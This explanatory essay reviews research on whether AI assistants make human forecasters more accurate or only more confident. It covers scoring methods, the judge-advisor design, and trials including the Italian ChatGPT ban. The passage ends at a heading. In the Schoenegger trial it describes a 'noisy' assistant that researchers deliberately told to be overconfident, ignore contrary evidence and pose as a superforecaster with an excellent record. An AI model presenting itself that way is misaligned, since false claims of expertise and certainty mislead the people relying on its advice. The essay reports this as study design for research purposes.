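# Do AI assistants make human forecasters more accurate or just more confident?

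## How forecasts, confidence and the use of advice are measured

In judgmental forecasting, people rather than statistical models estimate future events and quantities. The forecast can be a probability, such as a 30% chance that a government will fall before June, or a number, such as the closing value of a stock index on a given date. The combined forecasts of a crowd can be surprisingly accurate, as Schoenegger, Park and colleagues note in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). Much of that accuracy comes from superforecasters, a minority with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

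Many forecasters now have access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers have begun to test how these models affect their forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a chat assistant while they forecast six quantities, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in a month and the exchange rate of the dollar against the rouble. An assistant can change both accuracy and confidence, but the two need not change together, so researchers have to score the forecasts and measure confidence separately. They also need to measure how far people followed the advice and have a suitable group to compare them with.

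### Scoring a forecast

For a quantity, the simplest score is the absolute error, |F − A|, which is the distance between the forecast F and the actual value A. Errors in index points and errors in numbers of migrants cannot be averaged together directly. After cutting back the most extreme 5% of values at each end, Schoenegger and colleagues therefore divided every error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. An average error of 0.68 in their trial means 0.68 of those standard deviations. Cutting back the extremes mattered because participants could enter any number and some guesses were wild. On some questions, the raw group averages differed by up to three orders of magnitude.

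For an event that either happens or does not, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

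Now suppose the event has a true chance q. The score a forecaster can expect from saying p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and a forecaster who knows only the true chance, q, cannot average a score below it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for a forecast, p, that differs from the true chance, and it is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore expect their best Brier score when they state the probability they actually believe.

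The q(1 − q) term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between studies. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a set of 100 questions, half of them coin-flips and half of them rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips averages 0.125. Another who has no insight into the rare events but improves on the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks better. A score of 0.12 in one trial may reflect less skill than a score of 0.20 in another, so Brier scores are mainly useful for comparing forecasts on the same questions.

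A good Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with forecasts of each cardinal's chance of becoming pope in a conclave of 100. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope, but it doesn't help tell the cardinals apart. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. These forecasts have better resolution but worse calibration, because 20% of the front-runners become pope rather than 10%.

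The Brier score equals the calibration error minus the resolution, plus a term for the uncertainty of the question set. Over the 100 cardinals, the forecaster who says 1% throughout gets 0 − 0 + 0.0099 = 0.0099. The better-informed observer gets about 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099 = 0.0085, which is lower, and therefore better, despite the poorer calibration. Ranking the two by calibration alone would put them in the wrong order. The same could happen with an assistant that nudged everybody towards safe base rates (the frequency of similar events in the past), since calibration might improve while the forecasts became less informative.

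### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is more confidence than accuracy warrants. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that psychologists used the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, as when a student believes she got five answers right on a ten-item quiz but got three. Overplacement is thinking you did better relative to others than you did, as when she believes her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain that an estimate is correct. Experimenters usually test for it by asking people for a range they are 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile, and these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

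The three do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people who have just finished a task know their own scores imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay too close to what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others. If this is right, people should start to underestimate themselves when an AI assistant lifts their scores above what they expected. A drop in overestimation after AI help therefore need not mean that anyone has become better at judging their own abilities.

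The most common way of measuring confidence, asking people how sure they are of each answer, also has a problem. In one of the classic studies, people said whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and then gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. Someone who is too sure of an answer overrates both her performance and the precision of her knowledge, and the data can't be used to separate the two. Moore and Healy suggest instead asking people how many answers they think they got right over a whole set.

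Probability forecasts have the same ambiguity. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time is too certain about each event and also expects to be right too often. In forecasting trials, "confidence" can mean how far a probability is from 50%, the width of a range, a self-rating on a scale, or the score a forecaster expects, and a finding about one of these may not apply to the others.

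### Measuring the use of advice

To see what advice does to a judgment, psychologists use a simple experiment, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced, according to the short history in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. It runs in three steps. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate. The judge then sees an estimate from an advisor, who may be another person, a group or an algorithm. Finally the judge gives a second estimate, free to keep the first one or to change it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

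weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 means the judge moved halfway toward it, and 1 means the judge adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It is below 0 when the judge moves away from the advice and above 1 when the judge overshoots it.

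People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards advisors with a neutral description and 48% towards advisors who sounded expert. Psychologists call favouring one's own estimate egocentric discounting. It is generally a mistake when the two estimates are independent and about equally good, because their average then tends to be more accurate than either. The best weight in any given case depends on how accurate the person and the advisor are.

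An average weight can mislead about what individuals do. As Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, a judge who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In some earlier experiments, weights did cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. But when Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the mix of colours in moving patterns of pixels, with a machine's recommendation each time, most did average. That task is very different from geopolitical forecasting, so the main lesson for forecasting studies is that they should report the whole distribution of weights.

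The formula also needs a first estimate, which many trials of AI assistants do not collect. Participants in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues had the chat window open from the start and gave only one forecast per question, so nobody can tell how far the assistant moved them. The judge-advisor design records a first estimate but is somewhat less realistic, because people who open a chatbot at work often have not written down a number first.

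Weight of advice measures how much advice influences a forecast, but not whether that influence is good. Heeding advice tends to raise both accuracy and confidence, according to the literature review in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), but a high weight can accompany gains or losses in either. Overreliance is following AI advice when one's own judgment would have been better, and underreliance is failing to follow it when the advice was better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace measuring how people's estimates change.

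### A worked example

A forecaster gives a 60% chance to an event whose true chance is 65%, sees an AI's forecast of 90%, and moves to 75%. The weight of advice is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. The forecaster has become more confident, as probabilities are usually read, because the forecast has moved from 10 to 25 percentage points away from 50%.

The expected Brier score follows from (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q(1 − q) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275:

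| | Forecast | (p − q)² | Expected score | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster before advice | 60% | 0.0025 | 0.2300 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
| AI | 90% | 0.0625 | 0.2900 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Forecaster after advice | 75% | 0.0100 | 0.2375 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

The forecaster moved in the right direction but too far, from slightly too cautious to rather too sure, and the expected score worsened from 0.2300 to 0.2375. A weight of one sixth would have put the forecast at exactly 65%, and any weight between zero and one third would have improved on 60%. A weight of 0.5 is a sensible compromise between equals, but it can be too much when the advisor is further from the truth than the judge.

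### Compared with whom

Whether the help in this example counts as a success depends on the comparison. At 0.2375, the assisted forecaster does worse than the same person unaided but better than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name the two standards that studies apply: augmentation, where a human with AI does better than the human alone, and synergy, where the human with AI also does better than the AI alone. Synergy is much harder to achieve. The forecaster in this example achieves neither, because both require doing better than the human alone.

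Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On a task of classifying images of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Both tasks showed augmentation, because people did better with the AI than without it, but only the bird task showed synergy, because the combination also beat the AI alone. Augmentation may be all that matters where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide. Elsewhere, an organisation also needs to compare assisted staff with the AI alone to judge whether it should use the AI on its own.

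Most experiments don't measure how the AI performs alone, so they can't show whether a person working with AI does better than the AI would by itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as studies appear, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI alone. Across all 1,955, people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments cover many kinds of task besides forecasting and their results vary enormously, so neither average predicts what a given forecasting trial will find. The 171 results also may not resemble the rest.

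A control group with no help lets researchers test whether people should be given the tool, but people with a chatbot may forecast better simply because they spend longer on the questions. To keep the two experiences similar, Schoenegger and colleagues gave their control group a chatbot too, an older and weaker model instructed not to provide forecasts. Because this model was both less capable and barred from giving forecasts, the trial can't show which of the two differences mattered. It also included no unaided people. The researchers concede that their assistants could in principle have made forecasters worse than they would have been with no language model, although they think this unlikely.

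Discussion with other people is a more demanding control, because talking a question over with a peer also gives a forecaster a second opinion and a reason to think again. If forecasters with an AI improve no more than forecasters who talk to one another, the benefit may come from reconsidering, which a colleague could also have prompted. If they improve more, the AI is adding something that discussion does not. None of these human controls replaces testing the AI alone on the same questions with the same information.

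### Why the number of questions matters

In the worked example, the 75% forecast is worse than the 60% forecast, but it scores better whenever the event happens, which is 65% of the time. A trial with only this question would therefore usually give the wrong result. With six independent questions of the same kind, the worse forecaster would still score better about 32% of the time.

Recruiting more people does not solve this problem. If a thousand participants all move from 60% to 75%, their scores still depend on the same outcomes. The expected difference in score between the two forecasts is 0.0075 per question, while the difference on any single question has a standard deviation of about 0.14. It would take roughly 1,400 independent questions like this one for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Real assistants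 may have larger effects, which would take fewer questions to detect. But when everyone answers the same questions, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a limit set by the sample of questions.

In a trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, one question out of six reversed the ranking of two assistants. They had calculated that they needed 1,148 participants for adequate statistical power, but the participants answered only those six questions. Both assistants used the same model, but one was instructed to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Over all six questions, the average error was 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the biased one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Question 3 asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network, and many participants seem to have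 confused it with Bitcoin's price. Users of the biased assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without that question, the errors were 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 with the biased one, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues find this second ranking more plausible, and it probably is, but they decided to drop the question after seeing the data. Participants using either assistant were more accurate than the control group with or without question 3, so that main result is more reliable than the ranking.

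Repeating such a trial with new participants but the same six questions would settle little. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argue in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that a replication should use new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original. Pooling studies does not automatically solve the problem either. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, some experiments measured accuracy on 500 items and others on as few as 15, but the method weighted each result only by the variation among participants.

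Average scores are noisy even with 100 questions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, scored four language models on 100 questions and got average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.17. Each average therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.013 to 0.017, nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst models. Comparing forecasters question by question reduces the noise, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for all, and the shared difficulty cancels out. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) use this method in *ForecastBench*, a running test of AI forecasters, to detect differences that comparing separate averages would miss.

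However, their calculation treats every question as independent, and they acknowledge that related outcomes could make their conclusions look more certain than they are. The answers to ten questions about the next American president's policies, for example, depend largely on who wins the election. For this reason, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists outcomes that are as uncorrelated as possible, along with sufficient size, among the primary requirements for a question set. Related questions also favour overconfident forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who faces an even election, picks a winner and answers every dependent question as if the result were known. Half the time this fails completely, but otherwise it produces a better score than a calibrated forecaster could hope for on the same questions.

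## The case that assistants make forecasters more accurate

People who forecast alone may not know how often similar events have happened, may misjudge a quantity by a factor of ten, or may have a sound hunch but not know what number to attach to it. An assistant can help with all of these problems in a minute or two, at almost no cost. In a large randomized trial, people's errors fell by about a quarter when they used an assistant, even one instructed to forecast badly. Financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate when Italy lost access to ChatGPT. Both findings are real, but they support a narrower claim than the headline figures suggest.

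### Machine help before language models

In 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Three research groups competed to combine human judgment with statistical models. One group built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE's eight-month trial in 2019. SAGE had 547 forecasters, and a separate control group had 538. The 398 questions covered subjects such as elections, flu cases and the price of petrol in Nairobi.

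SAGE randomly assigned its forecasters to see historical data, the same data with a statistical model's forecast, or an interactive version in which they could adjust the model. ARIMA, the model most of them saw, projects a series of numbers forward from its own past values and errors. It needs such a series, so it produced forecasts for only 177 of the 398 questions.

SAGE's best combined forecast, which pooled people's answers with those of the models, had a Brier score of 0.3065. The best combination of the control group's answers scored 0.3398. These scores add up the squared errors over all possible answers to a question, so they run from 0 to 2. The improvement is just under 10%, in line with the 10% IARPA gives for the whole programme.

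It is hard to attribute much of this to the models. SAGE's best combination also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. When Benjamin and colleagues applied their method of weighting forecasts to the control group's answers alone, they recovered 31% of the difference. Adding the SAGE forecasters' answers raised this to 97%, and adding the models' own forecasts accounted for the remaining 3%. Some of the SAGE forecasters had seen a model's forecast, which may have helped them, but a larger crowd would probably have helped anyway. In a cleaner test, the combined forecasts of SAGE forecasters who could see model forecasts were 6% better than those of SAGE forecasters who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

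Seeing the model's forecasts did not detectably improve the average person's accuracy. On a standardized scale where lower is better, forecasters who saw the model's forecasts averaged 0.039, those who saw only the data averaged 0.051, and the control group, on a different platform, averaged −0.021. Skilled forecasters did better with the model, scoring −0.618 on questions with data charts, against −0.545 in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need enough expertise to know when to use a model. That may be right, but they seem to have identified the skilled forecasters by their scores in the same trial. Scores also varied more among people who saw the model's forecasts, which by itself would make the best scores in that group look better.

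The stronger argument for combining people and models is that they often failed on different questions. The best statistical model beat the average person and came slightly behind the best combination of human forecasts, but the correlation between model and human scores across questions was only 0.3. Combining the two therefore gave some protection against the worst errors of either.

### A trial of two assistants

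ARIMA gives a forecaster only a number, whereas a forecaster using a language model can ask for background, test an argument or request a forecast on any subject. Schoenegger and colleagues expected this to help because people could use the model for whichever part of forecasting they found hardest.

On 21 November 2023, people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, forecast six quantities for December or the end of that month. Each person received one of three chatbots at random. They had to use it at least once but could otherwise rely on it as much or as little as they liked. Participants earned $5, and three people drawn from the ten most accurate won a further $100.

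Both assistants under test ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. The "superforecasting" assistant had instructions to start from how often similar things had happened, adjust for the case at hand, weigh arguments on both sides and give a range as well as a best estimate. The "noisy" assistant had instructions to take an extreme position, ignore base rates and contrary evidence, admit no uncertainty and pose as a superforecaster with an excellent record. The control group used a weaker chatbot, which ran on DaVinci-003 and had instructions not to forecast.

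The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the noisy one, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. The published improvements of 24% and 28% are the reductions as a share of the control group's error:

(0.89 − 0.68) / 0.89 = 24%

(0.89 − 0.64) / 0.89 = 28%

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.14 to 0.28 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.17 to 0.32 with the noisy one, so differences among participants are very unlikely to explain either result.

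Schoenegger and colleagues also had each assistant answer the questions without human involvement. The table shows the participants' average errors and the percentage by which each assistant's forecasts were above or below the actual outcome.

| Question | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with noisy assistant | Superforecasting assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone |
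|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers posted in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Dollar against the rouble | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

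The hash-rate question stands out because many participants seem to have mistaken it for a question about Bitcoin's price. Users of the noisy assistant gave a median forecast five orders of magnitude higher than the other participants did, and were at most half as likely to enter a number that could have been the price. Without this question, the average error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 with the noisy one. The improvements become 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the noisy one, and Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that the superforecasting assistant would help more.

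Both assistants beat the control group on five of the six questions. That is encouraging, but the confidence intervals above don't account for the small number of questions. One rough correction is to treat the six differences in the table as the data. The superforecasting assistant's average benefit is then 0.21, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.40, and the noisy assistant's is 0.25, with an interval of about −0.02 to 0.51. These intervals are only approximate because the six questions were chosen for variety, not at random. They suggest that the superforecasting assistant would probably help on other questions of this sort, but that the benefit could be much smaller or larger than 24%.

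### Skill, difficulty and the crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues had three other hypotheses. One was that AI would help less skilled forecasters most, as researchers had found it does for weaker performers in customer support, writing and several other kinds of work. But the estimated difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters was almost exactly zero for both assistants.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that better and worse forecasters benefit equally. To measure skill, the researchers had participants give probabilities for three events, such as a strong earthquake somewhere in the world before the end of the year, and guess the average answers of other participants. They then split people into a better and a worse half. In the control group, the better half made only slightly smaller errors in the main task, and the difference was not statistically significant,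 so we can't learn much from this split about which forecasters an assistant helps. The estimates of the difference in benefit are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, more than half the size of the superforecasting assistant's whole effect.

The researchers did not predict how difficulty would affect the assistants' benefit. A tenth of the control group rated how hard each question seemed, and the questions on migrants and the hash rate were rated hardest. Neither assistant helped significantly more or less on these two questions than on the other four. When the researchers dropped the hash-rate question, the noisy assistant appeared to help less on hard questions, but the only hard question left was the one about migrants. The noisy assistant's own forecast for that question was nearly six times the true figure, which is a simpler explanation than difficulty.

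Schoenegger and colleagues' remaining hypothesis was that the assistants would make the group's median forecast less accurate. Averages and medians of many forecasts tend to be accurate because people's errors partly cancel out. If everyone consults the same assistant, their errors may become more alike and cancel less.

Over all six questions, the median forecasts had an average error of 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the noisy one. Without the hash-rate question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the noisy assistant's crowd went from the most accurate to by far the least accurate. The researchers' only firm conclusion about crowds is that the assistants did not consistently make them less accurate.

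With the hash-rate question excluded, the noisy assistant reduced the average individual's error by 29% but nearly doubled the error of the crowd's median forecast. Both can happen at once because a few wild guesses can dominate an average but hardly affect a median. An assistant that stops some people from guessing wildly, but pulls everyone in the same wrong direction, will reduce the average error and make the median forecast less accurate. The less accurate median could matter more to an organisation that pools its staff's forecasts.

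### Why a bad assistant helped

The noisy assistant's own forecasts were worse than the superforecasting assistant's on every question, but its users still beat the control group. On three of the six questions, they also beat the users of the superforecasting assistant. These results are hard to explain if assistants help by passing on good forecasts.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that conversation accounted for much of the improvement. Unlike the control group's chatbot, both assistants were willing to discuss the future in numbers, which may have prompted people to think harder. They also suggest that statements of quantified uncertainty helped, but that can hardly apply to the noisy assistant, which was instructed to acknowledge no uncertainty. Every group that used GPT-4-Turbo could get forecasts from it, so the trial can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of seeing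 a number.

A plainer explanation is that an inaccurate forecast can still be much better than a wild guess. Some participants evidently had little idea of the right order of magnitude. Schoenegger and colleagues observe that most of the noisy assistant's advantage came from its users making fewer errors large enough to be capped. The question about flights shows how this could work. The assistant's forecast was 46% too high, but its users' average error was only 0.03 standard deviations of the control group's errors. If they roughly followed its advice, the control group's errors must have been so widely spread that a 46% error was tiny by comparison.

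The other questions mostly fit. On the transport index, the noisy assistant was only 13% too high and its users did well. On migrants, where it was far off, they did barely better than the control group. On the rouble, where the published exchange rate gives anyone a sensible starting point, they did worse. The question on AI papers fits less well, because the assistant's forecast was more than four times the true figure and its users still beat the control group comfortably. Perhaps the control group's guesses were even further off, or users did not take the advice at face value.

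People usually move only part of the way towards advice, which could also have helped. Someone whose first guess is far too low can end up close to the truth by moving partway towards a number that is far too high. There are no first estimates from the participants, so nobody can check how often this happened.

The participants may also have received better advice than the table suggests. Schoenegger and colleagues set the model to vary its replies, so different people could get different numbers. People could ask for facts as well as forecasts, and GPT-4-Turbo still had its general knowledge under the noisy instructions. Part of the apparent benefit could also come from the control group's chatbot, a weak model that refused to forecast, if it made their forecasts worse by distracting them or wasting their time. A group with no chatbot would have shown whether it did.

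Of these explanations, protection against wild guesses has the most direct support. It is a real benefit, and the SAGE researchers reached a similar view of what their models contributed. But it limits what we can learn from the trial about other forecasters. An analyst who follows the rouble every day doesn't need help with its order of magnitude. Probability forecasts also leave less room for this kind of improvement, because nobody would take seriously an estimate of a candidate's chance of winning an election that was five orders of magnitude too low. The main task contained no probability questions, so the trial offers no direct evidence that an assistant improves probability forecasts.

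### Other limits of the trial

Schoenegger and colleagues changed their rule for extreme values after seeing the data. They had planned to cut back the top and bottom 5% of values only in the control group, but a few enormous errors in the other two groups dominated the averages, so they applied the rule to all three. The change is sensible and they disclose it. But wild guesses seem to be central to how the assistants helped, so the size of the effect may depend a good deal on the rule for extreme values.

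They also followed their original plan and excluded 161 of the 1,152 people they had recruited, for failing an attention check or not using their chatbot. But if a dull chatbot put off different people than a lively one did, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

We also can't tell from the trial whether the advice to reason like a superforecaster added anything to an ordinary chatbot, because no group used GPT-4-Turbo without special instructions. Later work gives reason to doubt that it did. When Schoenegger and colleagues tested many forecasting prompts on language models working alone, most of the effects were small. Before they corrected for the number of comparisons, six prompts seemed to improve accuracy, and one written by superforecasters seemed to reduce it.

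The model is now very old. In an earlier forecasting tournament, its predecessor GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a strategy that used no information. By July 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A current assistant with web search should be able to give far better advice than the participants received in 2023. But the human contribution may also shrink, as Schoenegger and colleagues recognise. They compare forecasting to chess, where a human partner could improve a strong program's play for about a decade, until the programs became too good.

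The trial also didn't measure confidence. Participants entered one number per question and didn't give a range, rate how sure they were or estimate how well they had done. Their average error fell, but whether their confidence rose, and by how much, is unknown. A measure of confidence would have been especially useful for the noisy assistant, because its instructions to sound certain and claim an excellent record were well suited to producing overconfidence.

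Schoenegger and colleagues published the trial in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 and called for further research on whether the pattern is robust. No replication seems to have appeared since. There also seems to be no large randomized trial from 2025 or 2026 that gives forecasters a current model and reports better accuracy as its main result. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) is the closest recent work, but it is small. It compares 14 three-person teams that had a language model with 12 that did not, and it focuses on differences among the people. The most useful next trial would give one group a current assistant and another group none, test both on at least a hundred questions, and ask everyone how accurate they expected to be.

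### Analysts who lost ChatGPT

Financial analysts forecast companies' earnings for a living, so they are a better guide to professional forecasting than paid volunteers answering questions about hash rates. Some analysts lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, when the Italian data protection authority ruled on 31 March that it broke privacy law and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until 28 April. The ban came without warning and was unrelated to how well analysts were forecasting.

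An early version of *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared analysts in Italy with analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. News about a company reaches both groups, so the comparison removes much of the effect of events at the company. The sample had 177 analysts and 112 companies, and the researchers identified the analysts in Italy by the country codes of their office phone numbers. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, these analysts became 10.9% less likely than analysts elsewhere to issue any forecast for a given company in a month.

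That version covered the number of forecasts analysts issued but not their accuracy. In the published study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the ban reduced both. They also used software that detects AI-generated text to check that analysts in Italy did use AI less during the ban. The negative effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted work, as one would expect if the loss of ChatGPT was the cause.

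This is the best field evidence for the position. It has an advantage over the trial because its comparison group had lost the tool, whereas the trial's had a weaker chatbot. Some analysts probably got round the ban by using a virtual private network to hide their location. If so, the measured effect understates the true one. Bertomeu and colleagues mention a separate study in which Italian programmers' output recovered within days as they found similar workarounds, although they think staff at large firms would have found this harder.

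But analysts' forecasts could have become worse after the ban even if ChatGPT had never made them better. Analysts who had built it into their routine had to rearrange their work at short notice in the middle of the busy spring reporting season, and that disruption alone could have made them less accurate. The ban also changed how many forecasts analysts issued, and perhaps which ones. If they dropped the easy updates and kept the difficult ones, average accuracy would fall even if nobody had become a worse forecaster. The evidence also covers only four weeks in one country, when ChatGPT was only a few months old.

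Other studies of analysts give the position some support, but their designs are less convincing. Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang's *AI-powered Analysts* finds that analysts issue more accurate earnings forecasts at brokerages that have integrated AI more deeply. The benefit is greater for analysts with less experience of the company, and the researchers attribute part of it to AI reducing the effects of tiredness and excessive optimism. However, brokerages choose how much to invest in AI, and those that invest most may also hire better analysts or give them more support.

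*Too Much of a Good Thing?* finds that moderate use of AI improves analysts' accuracy but heavy reliance weakens the gain. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) find that relative accuracy fell among analysts with heavy workloads after the data provider FactSet added generative AI to its platform.

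## The case that assistants add confidence without accuracy

A language model will give a fluent, detailed answer to almost any question about the future, including questions that nobody can answer well. Someone who reads a page of reasons why a share should rise will probably feel better informed, even if those reasons have no bearing on next month's price. On this view, an assistant's main effect is to make forecasters more confident in estimates that are no more accurate than before, with no sceptical colleague there to object.

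People who hold this view don't conclude that managers should avoid AI. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, recommend combining it with discussion and critical thinking. The view makes two claims, that confidence rises and that accuracy does not. The article's experiment on Nvidia's share price is better evidence for the claim about confidence than for the one about accuracy. The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from financial analysts.

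### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a chart showing a steep recent rise in the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. Each privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned some of them to discuss the forecast in small groups and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

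According to Çelebi's summary of the experiment, *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), the ChatGPT group and the peer discussion group started with similar forecasts. After the consultation, ChatGPT users raised theirs by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the second forecasts proved less accurate than the first among ChatGPT users, but significantly more accurate in the discussion group. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to do so.

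### How far the accuracy result depends on luck

Because the groups started in about the same place and moved in opposite directions, the share price largely determined which of them improved. Call the typical first forecast F. Raising it by $5.11 brings it closer to the outcome only if the price finishes more than half that distance above F. Lowering it by $2.20 helps only if the price finishes more than $1.10 below F. If people revised by about the average amount for their group, there were three possible results:

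| Price after a month | ChatGPT users | Discussion group |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2.56 above F | More accurate | Less accurate |
| In between | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| More than $1.10 below F | Less accurate | More accurate |

The experiment produced the result in the bottom row, but it could easily have produced the one in the top row. Suppose a share trades at about $100, its price a month later has a standard deviation of $10, and the first forecasts are centred in the right place. The price would then finish in the bottom row about 46% of the time and in the top row about 40% of the time. With a more volatile share, both figures would be closer to 50%. Having 300 participants doesn't reduce this uncertainty if they all forecast the price on the same date, and even if they forecast it on several dates, the experiment covered only one company.

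Tests on many shares are stronger evidence that the ChatGPT users moved in the wrong direction. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, had language models forecast returns from past returns and price charts. Individual shares tend to reverse recent movements over short periods, but the models projected trends forward and were too optimistic overall. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4 forecast an average gain of 2.2% in the next month, which compounds to about 30% a year. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, reports that better prompts reduce the extrapolation only modestly, even though the models have information about the bias. A manager who asks about a share that has just soared is therefore likely to get overly optimistic advice.

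That still doesn't show that ChatGPT is worse than no help. The experiment compares participants' unaided first forecasts with their revised ones, but it had no group that reconsidered alone, and people may revise their forecasts on a second look whatever they do in between. The comparison with the discussion group is even less informative on this point, because $2.20 of the $7.31 difference between the two groups' average revisions, or 30%, comes from the discussion group lowering its forecasts on average. That comparison might be useful to a firm choosing between a meeting and chatbot subscriptions, but most firms can do both.

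### Why the confidence result is firmer

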